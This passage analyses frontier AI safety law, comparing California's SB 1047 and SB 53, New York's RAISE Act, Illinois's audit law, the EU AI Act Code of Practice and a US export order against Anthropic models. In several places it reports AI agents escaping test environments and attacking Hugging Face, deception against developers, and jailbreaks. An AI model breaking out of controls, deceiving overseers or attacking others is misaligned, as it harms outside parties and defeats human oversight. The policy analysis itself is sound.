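The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much besides training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

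Developers would have assessed the risk themselves, without needing a permit, and sent the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after first releasing the model. The attorney general could have sued, and a court could have ordered a developer to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

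Under the bill, judges deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (29 September 2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and worried about holding back innovation in a state that he said was home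 to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom's objection about size is hard to take at face value, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His point about settings makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but less so for a model that can help someone design a pathogen, because the danger comes from what the model can do and who is using it. His request for better evidence was more reasonable. In 2024 developers had no agreed way to measure the risks that judges would have had to call reasonable or unreasonable, though courts do apply standards of reasonable care to other new technologies.

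### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it is much narrower than SB 1047 and relies on transparency.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales would be exempt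 from these duties.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

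Fifty casualties is a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over several incidents. If a model carried out 100 separate cyberattacks that each did $50 million in damage, none would reach the damage threshold, even though the total would be $5 billion.

Developers have to produce four kinds of document:

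| Document | Who must produce it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed every year | Large developers | The public |
| Transparency report, no later than the release of a new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
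| Report of a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using models internally, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. A smaller developer's transparency report needs little more than contact details, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by truthfully reporting that none were.

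An earlier, stronger draft of the bill required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. A later bill analysis from the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. Assessments of internal models also became confidential at that stage, so the public lost access to information about how developers use models internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved this kind of use, since it came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

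### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been hurt. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, for example, the developer would have to report the theft only once it led to death or bodily injury.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The only part of the definition that might apply covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

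The state could argue that a hacking test is not designed to make agents break out of the test. OpenAI could reply that finding a way past a restriction is not deception, or that a break-in at one company does not make 50 deaths more likely. Both readings are plausible. If the duty applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

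SB 1047 would have been less open to interpretation. It would have set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or technical controls failed critically, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The reporting requirement would have applied even if nobody had been injured.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed one. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and combined incidents. The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

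Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever raised the concern.

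These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of permitted recipients also does not include METR or journalists, so SB 53 would not resolve the worry that Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised about talking openly to outside experts.

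### How a promise becomes enforceable, and how to escape it

SB 53's most important provision requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, and then skips the test. Without such a law, critics could embarrass the company but would have trouble finding a rule it had broken. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company also claims to have followed its framework, that is a second violation, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

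The company can avoid both penalties by changing its promise before it releases the model. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could delete the sentence about outside experts on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change and the reasons for it by 1 July. The attorney general might argue that the old text remained binding until the new one was public, but the company could defeat that argument by publishing the change immediately. Nobody has to accept the company's reasons, whereas in the North Sea a material change to a safety case takes effect only after the regulator accepts it.

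When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework Anthropic published under SB 53, the company could have removed it by publishing a justification. That requirement still has some value, because it gives employees, customers and critics something to dispute. It also prevents a company from quietly ignoring a promise that it would be embarrassed to withdraw.

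A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter these companies much. A business with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the framework duty covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping a promised test let it release a model a week early and earn an extra $5 million, it would still profit after paying the maximum fine for that violation. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a company found to have broken its own safety rules might lose customers. But SB 53 does not let the attorney general ask a court to halt a release, a power that SB 1047 would have granted.

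A duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises to have at least ten outside experts test a model creates a legal risk for itself. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That wording describes an approach to outside assessment, as SB 53 requires, but OpenAI could consult nobody without breaking it. The company also calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and has not yet set any for harmful manipulation.

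When it announced this document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But only the newer document is its framework under SB 53, so the attorney general probably cannot penalise the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. However, the newer document refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and a false statement about either document could still be illegal.

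Even the newer document's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk would be hard to enforce. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the attorney general would have trouble proving a breach unless OpenAI's own staff had judged the risk too high. But OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers each model's risk acceptable and under what conditions that might change. In a lawsuit, this record could show whether OpenAI had a serious reason for releasing a model or came up with one afterwards.

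### The first disputes

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, before SB 53 became law, shows what the law's rule on timing could change. Google made the model available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google had signed the Seoul commitments, which promised public reporting but set no deadline for each model.

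Under SB 53, the report would have been due by the day of release. A company in Google's position might still claim an exemption, because the law does not count making a model available to others for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it as a release. That exemption makes sense for a small group of testers, but it would be a poor fit for a model offered to paying subscribers, even one labelled experimental. The deadline should be the easiest part of the law to enforce, because anyone can compare the date of the report with the date of the release.

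In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The nonprofit said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers.

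OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had High cyber ability and could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework and had said how it rated the model. To settle the dispute, someone would still have to decide what the framework meant and then examine OpenAI's evidence on how long the model could work alone. SB 1047 would have helped with interpreting the framework, because it required protocols to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether a developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such requirement. A court could interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them, as courts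 often do with contracts, which would give companies a reason to write more clearly.

Only the attorney general can bring such a case. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by the end of November 2026, although a confidential investigation could be under way. Eleven months is too soon to conclude that California will not enforce the law. Until the state brings a case, companies have little guidance on how strictly it will interpret their promises.

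### New York signed a ban and then removed it

New York came closer than California to enacting a limit on dangerous releases. Under the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a large developer could not have released a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it the next year. City & State New York (2025) describes her proposed amendments as a complete rewrite and reports that legislative leaders strengthened them somewhat.

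Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the whole original article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the ban on unsafe deployment. The act that Hochul signed in December therefore included the ban, but the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 does not.

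The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported the lower figures on the day of the December signing because the two sides had already agreed on them. The final law also has no requirement for annual audits and no section protecting whistleblowers. According to Cooley, the amendments removed both, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had removed the whistleblower section.

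New York also removed the part of its frontier model definition that covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model and can acquire much of its ability with far less computing power. The final version keeps only the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer could distil a frontier model into a smaller one that falls outside the law.

In other respects New York's law is stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. To register, a developer must name its owners and contacts and pay a fee, but it does not have to show that its models are safe.

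New York's new office may matter more than the registration requirement. Cooley notes that the office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and that the department housing it is an active regulator with experience of cyber incidents. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no similar power. New York could therefore make companies' disclosures easier to compare without passing another law, for example by requiring every developer to report the same test results.

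### What happened when factories had to publish their pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory, a US pollution register, is one of the best-studied disclosure laws. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released each year, but the disclosure requirement did not force them to pollute less. The government began publishing the figures in 1989.

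Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by roughly 45 percent over about a decade. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. These results are good evidence that investors learned something new and that some managers responded.

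The full 45 percent is much weaker evidence, because other pollution laws were tightening in the same years. Factories also did not have to report chemicals they used below a threshold amount, so a factory that dropped just under it would seem to have stopped polluting. Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the real fall could be as small as about 27 percent.

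The factories also measured or estimated their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and Hamilton, compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the readings, and the figures for lead and nitric acid looked particularly unreliable.

AI companies' transparency reports are harder to use than factories' reports of chemical releases. A newspaper could rank local factories by the pounds they released, but it could not rank OpenAI and Anthropic this way because each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. A report that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability may also convince investors that the company is ahead, whereas a factory that releases more of a chemical is wasting material and inviting lawsuits.

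Pollution also happens every year, so readers could check whether the numbers were falling. Catastrophic AI risk might remain high for years without an accident, so a year without a disaster after an alarming report would not show that the developer's safeguards worked. Readers therefore depend more on someone checking the developer's evidence directly, as the air monitors checked the factories.

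### Audits in Illinois from 2028

California's expert group had recommended third-party assessments, calling independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", according to MultiState. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

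The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of its definitions and its framework duty from California. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The table compares the act with the other laws and with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
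|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

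An auditor in Illinois may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to view it on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

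Suppose a developer's framework promises outsiders two weeks to test each model, but the developer gives them nine days. In California, the public might learn of this only through a leak. In Illinois, an auditor who saw the schedule would have to consider whether the shortfall was a material deviation and, if so, report it. An auditor could also have examined the disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex by reading OpenAI's tests of the model's autonomy and asking staff how they had understood the framework before the launch.

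But these audits check whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that promised only nine days and kept to that would pass. If a developer rewrote its promises, the audit would do little more than confirm that it had published the new text and its reasons on time.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. SB 315 forbids tying the auditor's pay to the audit's result but does not require a developer to change auditors. The developer may also redact the copy of the audit report it gives to Illinois, whereas SB 1047 would have entitled California's attorney general to the full report on request. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The official who decides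 whether to sue may therefore not know everything the auditor found.

Audits also require qualified auditors. The California draft that postponed audits until 2030 was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, while Illinois has allowed about 18 months. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol with the state and people could report misconduct. A register could help developers and investors avoid auditors with bad records. But SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so the register would not by itself lead to audits of frontier models in California.

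## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to take a dangerous model off the market. None of the American state laws gives officials that power. The Act leaves developers to make the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they should make it. A developer that follows the Code sets its own thresholds, argues that its model is safe enough, and sends the argument to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

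### Which models the Act covers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. It also reports that the systemic-risk duties still apply to models released under an open licence.

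The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate models. The computing threshold therefore works as a first filter, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the stricter European duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

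In July 2025, the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). It may soon cover too many other models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A low threshold is safer than one that misses dangerous models, but it could leave the AI Office with less attention to give each model.

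### From risk tiers to a decision

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

The developer first writes a framework that describes its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and who in the company is responsible for them. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model.

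Next, the developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. This guards against weak elicitation, which can undermine an inability argument. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

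Qualified outsiders must also test the model unless the developer searches for them early and cannot find any, or the model is about as safe as an existing "safe reference model" or safer. A developer that cannot find outside testers must allow for the extra uncertainty. A model released before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, as long as the developer understands the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

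The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it needs measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. GPT-6 Astra appears to have reached the top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so this rule would require OpenAI to add a higher one. As of May 2026, the framework had no tiers for harmful manipulation, which also appears to fall short of the Code.

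The developer must include a safety margin when it compares a model with its tiers. According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Examples include later improvements to the model, tests that missed some of its abilities, and safeguards that users get around.

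The Code requires a developer to justify the margin it adds to a model's test results, but does not say how large the margin should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tier begins when amateurs using the model solve 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and that they solve 28 percent in tests. If the developer adds 6 points for likely improvements and 8 for ability the testers may have missed, the total is 42 percent and the model needs the tier's safeguards. If the developer adds only 5 points altogether, the total is 33 percent and the model does not need them.

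The code's most important rule is that developers "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, the developer must take measures to make them acceptable before proceeding. These include adding safeguards, repeating the assessment and, where necessary, withholding, restricting or recalling the model.

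Finally, the developer must write a Model Report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would invalidate the explanation. The report is close to a safety case. The developer must update it if its justification weakens, for instance after a serious incident. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update every six months.

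### Who sets the line and who sees the evidence

Under the Code, each developer decides what risk is acceptable, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The Code limits this freedom by requiring state-of-the-art methods and a written justification. Unlike the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, it has no general exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful, though a developer could try to write one into its own criteria.

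Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, though the Office can challenge their judgement. North Sea operators, by contrast, must wait for their regulator's acceptance. The Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results.

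The AI Office sees much more than the public does:

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full text, apart from anything that national security law protects | A summary on the same condition, without sensitive details |
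| Test transcripts | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more on request | No required publication |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates | No required publication |

Keeping the report confidential could strengthen oversight, because the developer can include evidence that would help attackers or rivals if it were public. But outsiders have to trust the AI Office to read the report critically, and they may not even see a summary, since the developer publishes one only "if and insofar as necessary". The Commission must, however, publish a list of the models with systemic risk, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

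Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Unlike California's law, the Code covers theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. If the five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to report it by 25 July 2026, ten days earlier than California might have required.

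### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said it "supports AI safety" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

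Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either. These companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the law, but following it is not conclusive proof that a company has complied. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

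The public may see little of what companies give the AI Office under the Code. Mistral had signed the Code but had no published safety framework in METR's December 2025 survey. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the Code requires it to give the AI Office a framework, but it might not have to publish one.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The AI Office can demand documents from a provider and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has found to be a serious and substantiated concern. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first try to resolve the issue through a structured dialogue.

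The power to evaluate models could matter more than the power to fine developers, because a regulator that couldn't evaluate models would depend on the developer's own tests. Britain relies on voluntary testing, and Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, according to Mondaq.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the maximum fine for some violations, such as inadequate safety measures, is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A fine of that size could make it unprofitable to skip a safety test to release a model a week early.

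The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

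Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. She also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is more permissive, because it allows developers to release a model with dangerous abilities if they judge that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

On 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their models' escapes from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and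 had learned of some cases from the press.

Virkkunen said that the Commission could open investigations next. So far the Commission has only asked questions. It does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules by early December, though four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case.

### The gap for internal models

The Commission asked about incidents during testing, but the Act may not cover models that a developer is only testing. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before market entry, so incidents in test environments may escape regulation. In its guidance, the Commission says the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers "placing such models on the market".

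Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers it still an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Suppose a developer builds a new model into a coding agent and lets its engineers in Dublin use it, but never sells it. Under the Act, supplying an AI system for the developer's "own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, adds that when a developer puts into service a system built on its own model, the model should count as placed on the market. The Dublin agent could therefore bring the model under the Act.

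One objection is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the engineers worked only in San Francisco, the developer could also argue that it had not used the agent in the Union, though the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used the agent's output.

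The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research meant to improve products. A model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would probably be exempt, but an internal model that helps build the developer's next product probably would not. He also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act could then cover weaker internal systems while missing the most capable ones.

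This argument is plausible for a model that employees use every day. It is much weaker for the incidents of 2026, because the Act separately exempts testing before a developer puts a model into service or on the market. Even on Pistillo's reading, a model that broke out during its first tests might not be covered unless the developer had already released it or begun using it internally.

Arab48 reports that Virkkunen responded to critics by saying that the EU has enough tools and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code supports her second claim, because it requires developers to manage risks during development and to stop developing a model if the risks are unacceptable. The Model Report must also describe how a model helps to build other models and how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months.

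This reply works better for a model that the developer eventually releases than for one it never releases. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and a developer in that position could argue that the Act never applied to the model. A voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. The Commission could clarify its position by bringing a case over an internal model, although a court might reject the Commission's interpretation.

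Even after a favourable ruling, the AI Office would depend on developers to notice incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, so they cannot report every incident. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. An embedded evaluator could examine a model before its release, but the developer might refuse access if it believes the Act does not cover the model.

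## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the bills on who may stop a model

In June 2026, an export order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Anthropic could give only its own understanding of the reason for the order. The shutdown came seven weeks before the European Commission gained the power to take a model off the market. Since the shutdown, members of Congress have worked on several bills about who may stop a model and on what evidence, but none had become law by early December.

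### A voluntary policy and a compulsory order

The Trump administration had only just chosen a voluntary approach. In the first days of June, the president signed an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. It also required a framework of standards. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House sent a draft of the framework to the leading developers in July but had not published it by the end of that month.

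On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to other countries, and US rules can treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem.

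Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the department had not ordered a general shutdown.

The department cited national security. According to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it understood the government to believe it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, describes reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China. These accounts disagree on which model was vulnerable. Amazon develops competing models, so outsiders had reason to ask whether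 the department had checked Amazon's complaint carefully.

Anthropic objected to the process, not to the government having a power to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls, without saying what had changed (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It began restoring access the next day.

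### Reasons to keep the criterion secret

The existence of a jailbreak cannot have been the department's only criterion, because AISI's testers had found ways around the protections of every system they tried, yet this order named only Anthropic's models. The department may have judged this jailbreak unusually easy or unusually dangerous. It may also have treated Anthropic more harshly than it would have treated another company. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The ban is weak evidence of retaliation, but without a public criterion it is hard for Anthropic to show unequal treatment or for the government to disprove it.

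The government has good reasons to keep some things secret. If it had published the jailbreak, anyone could have tried it before Anthropic fixed it. A developer cannot train its model on the answers to a secret hacking test, or keep the model just below the score that would trigger action. And if the evidence comes from spying on foreign hackers, publishing it could expose the source.

These are much stronger reasons to hide the evidence and the test questions than to hide the rule. An examination board publishes the syllabus and the pass mark but keeps the questions secret until the exam. The government could similarly publish the level of danger at which it will act, show the evidence to the developer, and let a judge read it in private.

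A public rule also gives developers time to prepare. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready in 2025 because its engineers knew roughly what the level required. If the government had announced beforehand that a serious jailbreak could lead to a ban on foreign users, Anthropic could have built a way to verify nationality, and American customers might have kept their access.

### Anthropic's change of position

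Two days before the order, Amodei had asked in his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" for a law that would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic argued transparency alone was no longer enough, pointing to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser.

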